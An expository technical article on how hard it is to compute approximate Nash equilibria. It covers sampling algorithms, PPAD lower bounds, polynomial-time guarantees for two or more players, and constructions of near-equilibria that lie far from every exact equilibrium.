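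Reading off binary digits in step 3 requires a gate that compares two probabilities and outputs 1 if the first is larger and 0 if it is smaller. When they are equal, however, any output is consistent with equilibrium, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that no choice of payoffs avoids this. The result at a point on the border between two tiny cubes could therefore be meaningless. To fix this, they run the calculation at many points of a very fine grid around the given point and average the results, so that the few points on a border have little effect on the average.

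### Why the hard epsilon was so small

The coordinates in this construction need m correct binary digits, so the gates' errors, and therefore epsilon, must be exponentially small. Chen and colleagues replaced the cube with a grid that has many dimensions but only a constant number of points along each, so each coordinate needs only a few digits.

They also introduced generalized circuits, which separate the gates from the game. A generalized circuit has variables between 0 and 1 and gates that impose arithmetic, comparison and logical constraints, each up to an allowed error. Its wires may form loops, so finding values that satisfy all the gates is a fixed-point problem. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) showed that this problem is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for any constant error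 of 1/6 or more.

So the gates can be quite imprecise. Epsilon has to be small because just two players represent all of them. A player who represents a thousand gates gives each a probability of about 1/1000, so a completely wrong gate lowers that player's payoff by only about a thousandth of the payoff range. If epsilon is a constant, a fixed fraction of the gates can be wrong without either player being able to gain more than epsilon by deviating.

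### Sampling an equilibrium

For constant epsilon there is indeed a faster method, and it has nothing to do with following paths. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that every two-player game has an epsilon-equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly from a list of only

k = 12 ln n / epsilon²

pure strategies, rounded up, with repetitions allowed.

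The proof starts from an exact equilibrium (x\*, y\*), which exists by Nash's theorem. Draw k strategies at random from x\* and let x′ be the mixed strategy that picks uniformly from the list. Do the same with y\* to get y′. The pair (x′, y′) is an epsilon-equilibrium if, for player 1 and likewise for player 2:

- the expected payoff under (x′, y′) differs from that under (x\*, y\*) by less than epsilon/2;
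- no pure strategy earns as much as epsilon/2 more against the opponent's sampled strategy than against the original one.

To see why, take any pure strategy i of player 1. With i, player 1 earns less than epsilon/2 more against y′ than against y\*. Because (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium, playing i against y\* earns player 1 at most the equilibrium payoff, which is less than epsilon/2 above player 1's payoff under (x′, y′). Player 1 therefore gains less than epsilon by switching from x′ to i.

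We still have to show that some sample meets all these conditions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of k independent draws between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2kt²), and the same bound applies to falling below it by t or more.

1. For the first condition, replace x\* by x′ and then y\* by y′. Each replacement changes a player's payoff by epsilon/4 or more with probability at most 2e^(−k·epsilon²/8). With two replacements and two players, the total is at most 8e^(−k·epsilon²/8), which is 8/n^1.5 for the chosen k.
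2. For the second condition, each pure strategy fails with probability at most e^(−k·epsilon²/2), or 1/n^6. There are 2n pure strategies, so the total is at most 2/n^5.

The sum is below 1 for every n ≥ 5, so at least one sample works. For n = 1,000 it is about 0.00025, so almost every sample works. But drawing a sample requires an exact equilibrium, which we don't have.

The algorithm therefore tries every pair of lists of length k and checks the deviation gains of each. There are at most n^k lists per player, so the running time is n^(O(log n / epsilon²)), which is quasi-polynomial for a fixed epsilon. If each player has n = 2^20 strategies (about a million), the polynomial n² is 2^40, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) is 2^400, and the exponential 2^n has more than 315,000 digits.

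The search is infeasible in practice. With n = 1,000 and a very lax epsilon of 0.5, each list has 332 entries, and there are more than 10^600 pairs of lists to check. For epsilon = 0.1, a list has fewer entries than there are strategies only when n exceeds about 11,200. The theorem matters for what it implies about the problem's difficulty.

The search can also find an epsilon-equilibrium whose payoffs come within epsilon of those in the best exact equilibrium. This works because the proof applies to any exact equilibrium, and the sampled pair gives both players nearly the same payoffs as that equilibrium does. Finding the best exact equilibrium is NP-hard.

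For m players with n strategies each, Lipton and colleagues' method needs lists of length 3m² ln(m²n)/epsilon². With three players, 1,000 strategies each and epsilon = 0.1, the length is about 24,600. The method still runs in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

### Why the search probably cannot become polynomial

The sampling algorithm makes it unlikely that finding an epsilon-equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete for constant epsilon. If it were, END OF THE LINE would also have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. This would contradict the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD (ETH for PPAD), the assumption that solving END OF THE LINE takes nearly exponential time, 2^(Ω̃(s)), where s is the total size of the two circuits. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than s by a power of log s, as in s/(log s)³.

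Under this hypothesis, Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that there is a constant epsilon > 0 for which finding an epsilon-equilibrium of a two-player game takes time

n^((log n)^(1−o(1)))

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. This nearly matches the sampling algorithm. The theorem doesn't say how small the constant is.

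An earlier argument by Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein gives the simplest explanation of the quasi-polynomial time. The argument starts with a game in which m small players on each side have two strategies each and interact with at most three players on the other side. Suppose that finding an approximate equilibrium of this game takes time 2^m, ignoring smaller factors, even if a small fraction of the players may play badly. Now divide each side into √m blocks of √m players. Two big players each choose one block and a strategy for everyone in it, so each has roughly n = 2^√m pure strategies. There are at most 3m interactions and m pairs of blocks, so a pair contains at most three interactions on average. Each pair of choices by the big players therefore involves only a constant number of interactions on average, and mistakes lower their payoffs by a constant amount. Since log₂ n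 is about √m, the time 2^m is roughly n^(log₂ n).

The argument must start from a problem that remains hard even when a fraction of the constraints can fail. Babichenko and colleagues had to assume that such a problem exists. Their PCP-for-PPAD conjecture states that, for some positive constants epsilon and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find values for a generalized circuit that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates to within epsilon. PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places.

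Rubinstein avoided the conjecture by building such proofs into the fixed-point problem. In the usual construction, neighbouring nodes of a path are neighbouring points in the cube, so the function moves a point noticeably in only a few coordinates. Rubinstein encoded the nodes with an error-correcting code, which puts any two far apart in a constant fraction of the coordinates. A solution that is wrong in a few coordinates then still identifies an end of a path. The hard part was ensuring that a player who sees only about √s coordinates can compute the next ones, which probabilistically checkable proofs made possible.

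In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, generated with one of its models. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that the proof covers the stronger, quasilinear form, in which the reduction makes an instance only slightly longer. The block argument requires this form because a reduction that squared the length would weaken a bound of 2^s to 2^√s. However, the fraction δ cannot be large, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial algorithm for every constant error and every constant δ above 1/5.

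### The ordinary hypothesis and the PPAD version

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-term clauses can be satisfied. The ordinary exponential time hypothesis states that solving 3-SAT with v variables takes time 2^(cv) for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude reported refutations of the hypothesis based on faster algorithms for 3-SAT.

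*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the reported algorithms do not directly contradict ETH for PPAD. They reduce the exponent by a power of log v, which the tilde in ETH for PPAD allows. The same reduction would refute a hypothesis that required an exponent proportional to v.

The same savings would carry over to END OF THE LINE, because a 3-SAT formula of roughly the same size as the circuits can express that a string is the end of a path. The running time would be 2^(s/polylog s), which is consistent with the hypothesis. An algorithm running in time 2^(s^0.99) would refute it. Saving a power of log s in the exponent changes only the o(1) term in Rubinstein's bound.

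### When epsilon shrinks slowly

The sampling algorithm's exponent contains 1/epsilon², which becomes the main cost as epsilon shrinks. The block argument gives a lower bound with only 1/epsilon. At epsilon = 0.01, for example, the exponents are 10,000 log n and 100 log n, up to constants. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, closed this gap in September. Let epsilon(n) tend to zero gradually, without sudden drops, and more slowly than 1/√n. Then, under ETH for PPAD and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, no algorithm finds an epsilon(n)-equilibrium of every two-player game in time

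n^((log n / epsilon(n)²)^(1−c))

for any constant c > 0. OpenAI's proof of the conjecture would leave only ETH for PPAD as an assumption.

In the block argument, smaller blocks rarely interact. A pair of blocks with b players each contains about b²/m interactions, so payoffs shrink by that factor and epsilon must be about b²/m. Then m is about b²/epsilon, and since log n is about b, the time 2^m becomes n^(log n / epsilon).

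Golowich instead makes the blocks unequal. One big player has blocks of h small players and the other has blocks of t, with t much smaller than h and t · h about m, so a typical pair of blocks still contains a constant number of interactions. The first player would normally need 2^h pure strategies per block, but Golowich keeps only about 2^t, chosen so that their mixtures can still represent every combination of values for the h small players, on a scale reduced to about t/√m. This shrinks payoffs to about t/√m of their original size, whereas equal blocks of size t would shrink them much further, to about t²/m. Setting epsilon to about t/√m and log n to about t gives m = (log n)²/epsilon², and the time 2^m becomes n^(log n / epsilon²).

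The limit 1/√n is natural because around that point the sampling algorithm takes more than 2^n steps, and it is faster to try all roughly 4^n pairs of supports and solve the linear conditions for an exact equilibrium.

### What polynomial time can achieve

For two players, a simple algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou finds a 1/2-equilibrium:

1. Choose any strategy a for player 1.
2. Let b be player 2's best response to a.
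3. Let c be player 1's best response to b.
4. Player 1 plays a and c with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 plays b.

Player 1 already plays a best response half the time, and so can gain at most 1/2. Player 2 can gain nothing against a and at most 1 against c, and so can also gain at most 1/2 on average. In some games, player 1 can gain exactly 1/2. Suppose that both players choose 0 or 1, player 1 wants to match, player 2 wants to differ, and a is 0. Then b and c are both 1, so player 1 matches half the time but could always match by playing 1.

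This algorithm uses at most three pure strategies, and no algorithm that uses a constant number of strategies can guarantee an epsilon below 1/2. Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi proved this with games in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, and any small set of one player's strategies loses to a single strategy of the other player. In any profile, some player expects at most 1/2. If the opponent uses few strategies, that player can get 1 by switching to the strategy that beats them all, a gain of at least 1/2. A random table of wins and losses has this property for sets of nearly log₂ n strategies, so the logarithmic lists in the sampling algorithm are about as short as possible for an epsilon below 1/2.

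Better guarantees came from minimising the largest gain a player can get by deviating. Tsaknakis and Spirakis repeatedly solve a linear program to find a direction in which this gain decreases. When no direction helps, they combine the current profile with strategies from the last linear program. This achieves an epsilon of 0.3393 plus any small constant, which remained the best guarantee for fifteen years. The analysis of this family of algorithms is already tight, so improving the bound required new constructions. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3 plus any small constant by changing the final step.

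*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that finds an (r + δ)-equilibrium of any two-player game with rational payoffs, where r is about 0.30954, in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/δ. It adds steps that choose good mixtures of the strategies found during the descent. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. An earlier preprint by Davit Gondauri, which reported a guarantee 7.5 · 10^-45 below 1/3, prompted Li and Li to look for a larger improvement.

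Between Rubinstein's unspecified constant and 0.30954, nobody knows whether a polynomial algorithm exists for two players.

For more players, the simple algorithm extends as follows. Suppose that polynomial time suffices for an α-equilibrium with r players, and add another player.

1. Fix any strategy a for the new player, and find an α-equilibrium among the others.
2. Let c be the new player's best response to it.
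3. The new player plays a with probability p and c otherwise.

The new player can gain at most p, and the others at most pα + (1 − p). These bounds are equal when p = 1/(2 − α), so the extension guarantees an ε of 1/(2 − α). A guarantee of 0.30954 for two players therefore gives about 0.592 for three. Li, Li and Deng use a different construction to improve the three-player guarantee to 1/2 plus any small constant. Applying the extension to their result gives 2/3 for four players, 3/4 for five, and in general 1 − 1/(k − 1) for k players, again plus any small constant.

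### Must the guarantee get worse with more players?

These guarantees approach 1, which every profile satisfies. Deng and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this is unavoidable under ETH for PPAD. For every fixed epsilon below 1, there is a constant number of players C for which no deterministic algorithm finds an epsilon-equilibrium in time

M^(O((log M)^(1−ξ)))

for any fixed ξ between 0 and 1, where M is the length of the payoff table. The result holds even for symmetric games with payoffs 0 and 1. It also holds if the algorithm may ignore any fixed fraction of the players below 1, such as 99 per cent, though C depends on that fraction.

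The proof converts a game G that is hard for a small epsilon into a game H that is hard for a large one. Each of the C players of H submits a list of t combinations of pure strategies in G, one per round. In each round, H scores each combination by how well its strategies do, on average, against the mixture of combinations the lists currently contain, then lowers the weights of poorly scoring lists until only a fraction q of the total weight is left. A player gets 1 if their list never loses weight, and 0 otherwise.

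After t rounds only q^t of the weight remains, so the players' average payoff is at most q^t, whatever they do. If q were 1/2, ten rounds would bring it below 0.001. But a player who submits the best-scoring combination in every round would almost certainly get 1, unless in some round nearly all the weight was on combinations that score almost as well. In that case, the mixture in that round gives an approximate equilibrium of G. So either the players of H can gain almost 1 on average by deviating, or their strategies give an approximate equilibrium of G. C does not depend on how many strategies G has, so the payoff table of H has polynomial size.

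### What is known for each range of epsilon

"Hard" in this table means that no polynomial algorithm exists if ETH for PPAD holds.

| Epsilon | Players | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (exact equilibrium) | 2 | PPAD-complete |
| Exponentially small, written in binary | Any fixed number from 2 | PPAD-complete |
| n^-c for any constant c > 0 | Any fixed number from 2 | PPAD-complete |
| Tends to zero gradually, more slowly than 1/√n | 2 | Sampling takes n^(O(log n / epsilon²)), which is essentially optimal under ETH for PPAD and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture |
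| A sufficiently small constant | Any fixed number from 2 | Quasi-polynomial, and hard |
| Constants from there up to about 0.30954 | 2 | Quasi-polynomial; whether polynomial time suffices is open |
| Any constant above about 0.30954 | 2 | Polynomial |
| Any constant above 1/2 | 3 | Polynomial |
| Any constant above 1 − 1/(k − 1) | k, for any fixed k from 4 | Polynomial |
| Any constant below 1 | A fixed number that depends on epsilon | Quasi-polynomial, and hard |

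## How can a profile with tiny gains be far from every exact equilibrium?

A player who is almost indifferent between two strategies loses almost nothing by choosing the worse one. Correcting the choice may move a probability from 0 to 1, but the player gains only the difference between the two payoffs. Etessami and Yannakakis compare this to a physical system in which the forces nearly cancel, although every point of exact balance is far away.

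How small epsilon must be to rule out profiles far from every exact equilibrium depends on how small a player's nonzero payoff differences can be in a game of a given size. With one player, the difference can be exponentially small in the game's encoding size. With three or more players, it can be doubly exponentially small, because expected payoffs involve products of different players' probabilities.

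### One player with two nearly equal strategies

Suppose a single player has a good strategy with payoff 1 and a bad one with payoff 1 − 2^-k. The only equilibrium is to always play the good strategy. A player who always plays the bad one could gain only 2^-k by switching, which is less than one millionth for k = 20. Always playing the bad strategy is therefore a 2^-k-equilibrium, but its distance from the only equilibrium is 1.

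The payoff 1 − 2^-k is a fraction whose numerator and denominator take about 2k bits together. The gain is therefore exponentially small in the size of the game, and an exponentially small epsilon is already not enough in general. (Someone could object that rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 would make the gain large. Adding a third strategy that pays 0 fixes the scale and leaves everything else as it was.)

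An even smaller epsilon helps in this game. A player who uses the bad strategy with probability p would gain p · 2^-k by dropping it, so an epsilon of 0.01 · 2^-k keeps p to at most 0.01. This epsilon takes only about seven more bits to write than 2^-k.

The game also shows that a weak approximate fixed point, which Nash's function barely moves, can be far from every exact fixed point. The function changes p to p/(1 + p · 2^-k), which increases 1/p by exactly 2^-k, so p takes 2^k applications to fall from 1 to one half. For k = 20, that is more than a million steps, each of which moves the profile by less than one millionth.

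*On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* gives a version with any number of players. Each player has one strategy that always yields 1/2 + δ and another that always yields 1/2. If everyone plays the worse strategy, each could gain only δ by switching, but in the only exact equilibrium everyone plays the better one. The distance to that equilibrium is 1, whether one averages over the players or takes the largest difference.

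### Making small numbers by squaring

In the one-player game, the tiny difference is written into the payoff table, and halving it takes another bit or two. With several players, the equilibrium probabilities can produce a tiny difference that is not in the table.

If two players each play some strategy with probability p, independently, both do so with probability p². Now suppose the payoffs force a third player to play some strategy with probability exactly p², and force others to copy that probability. The same trick then gives p⁴, and so on. Starting from 1/2, the sequence is 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, and after m squarings it reaches

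t = 2^-(2^m)

Each squaring doubles the number of binary digits but adds only a limited number of strategies, with payoffs that take few digits to write. Two-player games cannot encode this squaring because their equilibrium conditions are linear. For them, an epsilon with polynomially many bits is enough to guarantee that every epsilon-equilibrium is near an exact one.

### A game that fixes a player's probability

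The construction must force a player to use a strategy with a prescribed probability. To do this, Etessami and Yannakakis use V. Bubelis's method for turning a polynomial into a three-player game in which player 1's equilibrium probability is a root of the polynomial.

For a linear polynomial f(z) = c₀z + c₁, each player chooses 0 or 1. The polynomial must be negative at 0 and positive at 1, so that its only root lies strictly between them. The payoffs are:

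| Choices of players 1, 2, 3 | Payoff to 1 | Payoff to 2 | Payoff to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | c₀ | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | c₀ | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | c₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | c₁ | 1 | 0 |

Player 2 wants to match player 3. Player 3 wants to differ from player 2, except that player 3's choice makes no difference when players 1 and 2 both play 1. Player 1 gets nothing for playing 0, and gets one of the coefficients for playing 1, depending on player 2's choice.

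Let z be the probability that player 1 plays 0, and b the probability that player 2 does. In any equilibrium, z must be the root of f:

1. Playing 1 earns player 3 an expected b − z(1 − b), and playing 0 earns exactly the opposite. If b were greater than z(1 − b), player 3 would play 1. Player 2 would match it, making b zero, which is a contradiction. If b were smaller, player 3 would play 0 and so would player 2, making b equal to 1 and z(1 − b) equal to 0, another contradiction. So b = z(1 − b), which gives b = z/(1 + z).
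2. Playing 1 therefore earns player 1 an expected c₀b + c₁(1 − b) = f(z)/(1 + z), while playing 0 earns nothing. If f(z) were positive, player 1 would always play 1, so z would be 0, but f is negative there. If f(z) were negative, player 1 would always play 0, so z would be 1, but f is positive there. Hence f(z) = 0.

Player 2 now mixes and must be indifferent, so player 3 plays 0 and 1 with probability one half each. The equilibrium is therefore unique, and every player uses both strategies.

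For f(z) = z − 1/4, player 1 plays 0 with probability 1/4, and player 2 plays 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8. Player 1's expected payoff from playing 1 is then 0.2 · 1 − 0.8 · 0.25 = 0, the same as from playing 0. Player 3's expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.25 · 0.8 = 0 from playing 1, and also 0 from playing 0.

The construction extends to polynomials of any degree d with a single root between 0 and 1. Players 2 and 3 then each have d + 1 strategies, and player 3's payoffs make each of player 2's probabilities equal to z times the next one. Player 1's expected payoff from playing 1 is again f(z) divided by a positive number. For f(z) = 2z² − 1, player 1 receives 2, 0 or −1 for playing 1. At equilibrium, z is 1/√2, about 0.707, and player 2's probabilities are about 0.227, 0.320 and 0.453.

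### Letting one probability determine another

The coefficients can depend on what other players do. Suppose that when players 1 and 2 both choose 1, player 1 loses 1 if two other players both play certain strategies, and gets 0 otherwise. If those two play these strategies with probabilities p and q, the expected value of c₁ is −pq. With c₀ = 1, the gadget then behaves as if the polynomial were z − pq, and player 1 must play 0 with probability pq. The two outside players' payoffs don't depend on this gadget, so it doesn't affect their incentives.

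A gadget for z − p copies a probability, and one for z − 2p doubles it. Squaring requires a copy because a single player's probability enters an expected payoff only to the first power. To get p², two different players must each play a strategy with probability p.

If every gadget had its own three players, ten squarings would need more than sixty players. The payoff table would then have more than 10^18 rows, and its size would grow exponentially with m. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore share a fixed number of players among all the gadgets.

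Call the arithmetic steps gates, and let n be their number. Here n = m + 2, with one gate for the starting value 1/2, m for the squarings and one to double the result. Five players share the work:

- A has a block of two strategies for each gate. Within a block, A acts as player 1 of a gadget that carries out the gate's operation.
- B and C have the same blocks as A. Within each block, they act as player 1 of a gadget that copies A's value.
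- D and E act as players 2 and 3 in all of these gadgets. Each has 3n blocks, one for each gate and each of A, B and C.

A gadget affects payoffs only if all three players choose strategies from its blocks. If A gives each block a total probability of 1/n, then in equilibrium A plays one strategy of a gate's block with probability v/n and the other with probability (1 − v)/n, where v is the gate's value. The payoffs compensate for the factor 1/n. In a squaring gate, for example, the loss of 1 becomes a loss of n², because the probability that B and C both play the relevant strategies is (v/n)².

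These rules determine the probabilities in order. A's first block must represent 1/2, B and C must copy it, A's second block must represent the product of their copies, and so on up to t and 2t.

### Keeping the blocks equal

So far nothing stops A from putting most of the probability on one block. Etessami and Yannakakis prevent this by giving each of the five players a partner, who picks one of that player's blocks. If both choose the same block, the player receives a large bonus M and the partner loses M. This is a version of matching pennies, in which one person wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ.

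Suppose that in some equilibrium a player's blocks had different total probabilities. The partner would avoid the most likely blocks, so strategies in those blocks would never earn the bonus. The partner has at most 3n choices, so the player could earn an expected bonus of at least M/(3n) in some other block. If M is large enough, this outweighs all the gadget payoffs, so the player would give the most likely blocks zero probability, which is a contradiction. The blocks must therefore have equal probability.

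The result is a game with ten players and a unique equilibrium in which every strategy has positive probability. For m = 10 its table has about 1.6 · 10^14 rows, far too many to write out, but the number of rows grows only as the tenth power of n.

Another construction by Bubelis turns this into a three-player game. Player 1 of the new game has one strategy for every strategy of each of the ten old players, and in equilibrium plays it with a tenth of its old probability. The strategies that stood for t and 2t therefore have probabilities t/(10n) and 2t/(10n). The equilibrium is still unique. Each further squaring gives player 1 only 27 more strategies:

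| Squarings m | t | Strategies of player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 81 |
| 3 | about 0.004 | 135 |
| 5 | about 2.3 · 10^-10 | 189 |
| 10 | about 5.6 · 10^-309 | 324 |
| 20 | a decimal point, then more than 315,000 zeros | 594 |

### A bet on which strategy is likelier

Etessami and Yannakakis add a fourth player to this game because its tiny probabilities alone don't put a profile far from equilibrium. The fourth player bets on one of two player 1 strategies, the one with probability t/(10n) or the one with probability 2t/(10n), and receives 1 if player 1 plays it and 0 otherwise. The bet doesn't affect the other three players' payoffs.

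In equilibrium, the first three players must play as before and the fourth must always bet on the likelier strategy, so the four-player game also has a unique equilibrium. If only the fourth player's strategy changes, so that this player always makes the wrong bet, the first three still have nothing to gain by deviating, because the bet doesn't affect their payoffs. The fourth could gain 2t/(10n) − t/(10n) = t/(10n), which is less than t. This profile is therefore a t-equilibrium, and its distance from the only exact equilibrium is 1.

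For m = 10, the gain is about 4.6 · 10^-311. Nash's function would correct the wrong bet as slowly as in the one-player game, and would need about 2 · 10^310 applications to reduce that bet's probability to one half. For m = 11, the standard double-precision format rounds both t and 2t to zero, so a program using it would score the two bets as equal.

The wrong profile does not have to contain such small numbers. If epsilon is only exponentially small, we can round the first three players' equilibrium probabilities to a grid that is fine enough to keep their gains within epsilon but whose points have only polynomially many digits. Rounding may set the probabilities of both strategies in the bet to zero, and the fourth player can then bet either way. An algorithm could easily output the profile with the wrong bet, even if it is guaranteed to return an epsilon-equilibrium.

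### Doing without the fourth player

Bubelis's reduction could also turn the four-player game into a three-player game, but it would divide the fourth player's probabilities by four, so the distance would be only about 1/4. Etessami and Yannakakis get a distance close to 1 by letting player 3 place the bet.

The construction starts again from the three-player game with the tiny probabilities, whose strategies we call old. Player 2 gets one new strategy, and player 3 gets two, one for each bet. Let L be larger than any payoff in the old game, and let r be a very large number.

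- If players 2 and 3 both use old strategies, player 1 receives the old payoff, player 2 receives rL plus the old payoff, and player 3 receives the old payoff minus L.
- If both use new strategies, player 1 receives 0, player 2 receives L, and player 3 loses L but wins 1 if the bet is right.
- If one uses an old strategy and the other a new one, all three receive 0.

Player 2 wants to match player 3's kind of strategy, old or new, and player 3 wants to avoid a match, so in equilibrium both must mix old and new strategies. Matching on old strategies is worth about r times as much to player 2 as matching on new ones. To make player 2 indifferent, player 3 must use the new strategies about r times as often as the old, and so must bet with probability at least 1 − 1/r, which is 0.999 when r = 1,000.

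When players 2 and 3 both use old strategies, everyone plays the equilibrium of the old game, so player 1's probabilities are unchanged. Player 3 must therefore always bet on the strategy that represents 2t. Moving all of this probability to the other bet changes the profile by at least 1 − 1/r, but player 3 would still gain less than t by deviating. Since r takes only about log r bits to write, it can be exponentially large without making the game's description much longer.

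### What the theorem states

The formal result, in the version that Etessami and Yannakakis published in 2010, is that there is a constant c > 0 with the following property. For every n there is a four-player game of encoding size proportional to n that has a unique equilibrium and also an epsilon-equilibrium at distance 1 from it, where

epsilon = 1/2^(2^(n^c))

up to a constant factor in front of n^c. The same holds for three players with a distance of 1 − 2^-poly(n), where poly(n) is a polynomial in n.

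Here n is the length of the whole game, not the number of gates. The constant c appears because the payoff table is polynomially longer than the number of squarings. If m squarings need a table of length n = m^a, then m = n^(1/a), so c = 1/a. In his 2008 survey, Yannakakis states the three-player result with n in place of n^c, which is stronger than what the journal article proves.

Even with one player, epsilon has to be exponentially small in the encoding size. With three or more players, an exponentially small epsilon is not enough. Neither is 2^-(n²), 2^-(n^100) or any other epsilon with polynomially many bits, because 2^(n^c) eventually exceeds every polynomial in n.

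Each game also has only one equilibrium, so the distance doesn't come from choosing the wrong equilibrium among several. When Etessami and Yannakakis first announced the result in 2007, they wrote that being "almost" at a Nash equilibrium "emphatically does not imply" being near one. They had developed the construction to show how hard it is to approximate an exact equilibrium. With gates for other operations, the same kind of bet can decide questions about arithmetic circuits and sums of square roots.

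### Players who all want the same thing

The wrong bet comes at the end of a long construction in which players have conflicting goals. Partners try to avoid each other, and helpers try to match or differ. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conflict is unnecessary, using a much shorter construction in which all players receive the same payoff.

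They start from a function of several variables between 0 and 1 that one wants to make as small as possible:

(2x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − x₁²)² + … + (x_n−1 − x_n−2²)² − x_n · x_n−1

The squared terms push the variables towards 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and so on. The last term lowers the function as x_n rises, but only in proportion to x_{n−1}, which is tiny. The function is therefore almost flat at x_n = 0, although the true minimum has x_n = 1.

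An expected payoff cannot contain x₁², so Anagnostides and colleagues use copies too. They take four groups of m players with two strategies each, and write x_i, y_i, c_i and d_i for the probabilities with which these players use their first strategy. Apart from one further player, whose probability is zero in every exact equilibrium, the common payoff is the sum over i from 1 to m of

c_i · (x_i−1 · y_i−1 − x_i) + (d_i − 1/2) · (x_i − y_i)

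minus 2x_m + 2y_m, with x₀ and y₀ fixed at 1/2.

Each player c_i prefers its first strategy if x_i is less than the product of the two values before it. Each player d_i is indifferent only if x_i equals its copy y_i. The final terms make 0 the best value for x_m and y_m, whatever the other players do. But repeated squaring never reaches 0, so the values cannot follow it all the way to x_m and y_m.

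Let x_i and y_i both be 2^-(2^i) for every i below m, and let x_m and y_m be 0. Set every c_i to 0 and every d_i to 1/2. Only player c_m can now gain by deviating. Because x_m is 0 when it should be 2^-(2^m), player c_m can gain exactly 2^-(2^m) by switching.

No exact equilibrium is near this profile. Suppose an exact equilibrium had every d_i strictly between 0 and 1 and every c_i below 1. Every player d_i would be indifferent, so every x_i would equal y_i. No player c_i could gain by increasing c_i, so every x_i would be at least the square of the one before, and x_m would be positive. But x_m must be 0. So every exact equilibrium has some d_i equal to 0 or 1, or some c_i equal to 1, and is therefore at least 1/2 away from this profile.

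This game has 4m + 1 players, so its full payoff table has 2^(4m+1) rows, and 2^m is about the fourth root of that number. The gain is therefore only exponentially small in the size of the full table, which is also possible in the one-player game. The doubly exponential result requires a version with few players.

To do this, Anagnostides and colleagues let one player control all the x_i, another all the y_i, and a third all the c_i and d_i. Each player's numbers are now the probabilities of different strategies, so they can add up to at most 1. A spare strategy for each player takes the remaining probability, and 1/(4m) replaces the 1/2 next to d_i. No term of the payoff multiplies two probabilities of the same player, so the payoff still describes an ordinary game. For m = 10, the common payoff table has just 2,662 entries. In the profile corresponding to the earlier one, the third player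 plays each d_i with probability 1/(4m) and the spare strategy with probability 3/4, and can gain only 2^-1024.

The paper's overview promises a constant distance for three players, and the payoffs show that this is correct. The theorem itself gives a distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

1. If the third player does not use the spare strategy, its probability differs by 3/4 from the profile above.
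2. If the third player does use it, no other strategy can be better for that player. The earlier contradiction then applies unless some d_i with i below m has probability 0.
3. In that case, the second player earns at least 1/(4m) more from the strategy y_i than from the spare one, and so never plays the spare one. In the profile above, the second player plays it with probability at least 0.68.

The distance from every exact equilibrium is therefore at least 0.68, however large m is. This is less than the distance of almost 1 that Etessami and Yannakakis obtain, and their games have a unique equilibrium. But the new result covers a much more restricted class of games, and its proof fits on a page.

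Anagnostides and colleagues were mainly interested in players who make mistakes. In a perturbed version of a game, every player must play each strategy with probability at least epsilon. The equilibria that remain as epsilon tends to zero are called trembling-hand perfect, a concept the economist Reinhard Selten introduced. For the game with 4m + 1 players, they prove that for every epsilon from 2^-(2^m) to 1/2, the perturbed game has an exact equilibrium at distance 1/2 from every equilibrium of the original. They added the extra player for this proof. That player's probability is 0 in the original game and exactly epsilon in the perturbed one, which offsets the mistakes of the players c_i.

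An exact equilibrium of the three-player game is easy to find. All players receive the same payoff, so nobody can gain by leaving the combination of pure strategies with the highest payoff. A program can find that combination by reading the table's 2,662 entries once. Yet a profile in which no player can gain more than 10^-308 may be far from every exact equilibrium.

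## How small must epsilon be to guarantee nearness, and what does it guarantee otherwise?

For any game and any distance delta, there is an epsilon small enough that every epsilon-equilibrium lies within delta of an exact one. With two players, such an epsilon can be written with polynomially many bits. With three or more, a doubly exponentially small epsilon is always enough, and the games that include a bet on a tiny probability show that it is sometimes necessary. When epsilon is larger, a well-supported epsilon-equilibrium can be far from every exact equilibrium of its game, but it is always an exact equilibrium of another game with almost the same payoffs.

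### Why some epsilon always works

Let G(x) be the largest deviation gain of any player at the profile x. G(x) is never negative, because each player's gains average to zero, and it is zero if and only if x is an exact equilibrium.

Now take all the profiles at distance delta or more from every exact equilibrium. They form a closed and bounded set, and G is continuous, so G has a smallest value g on this set. The set contains no exact equilibrium, so g is positive. Any epsilon below g therefore works, because a profile whose gains are all below g cannot belong to the set. (If the set is empty, every epsilon works.)

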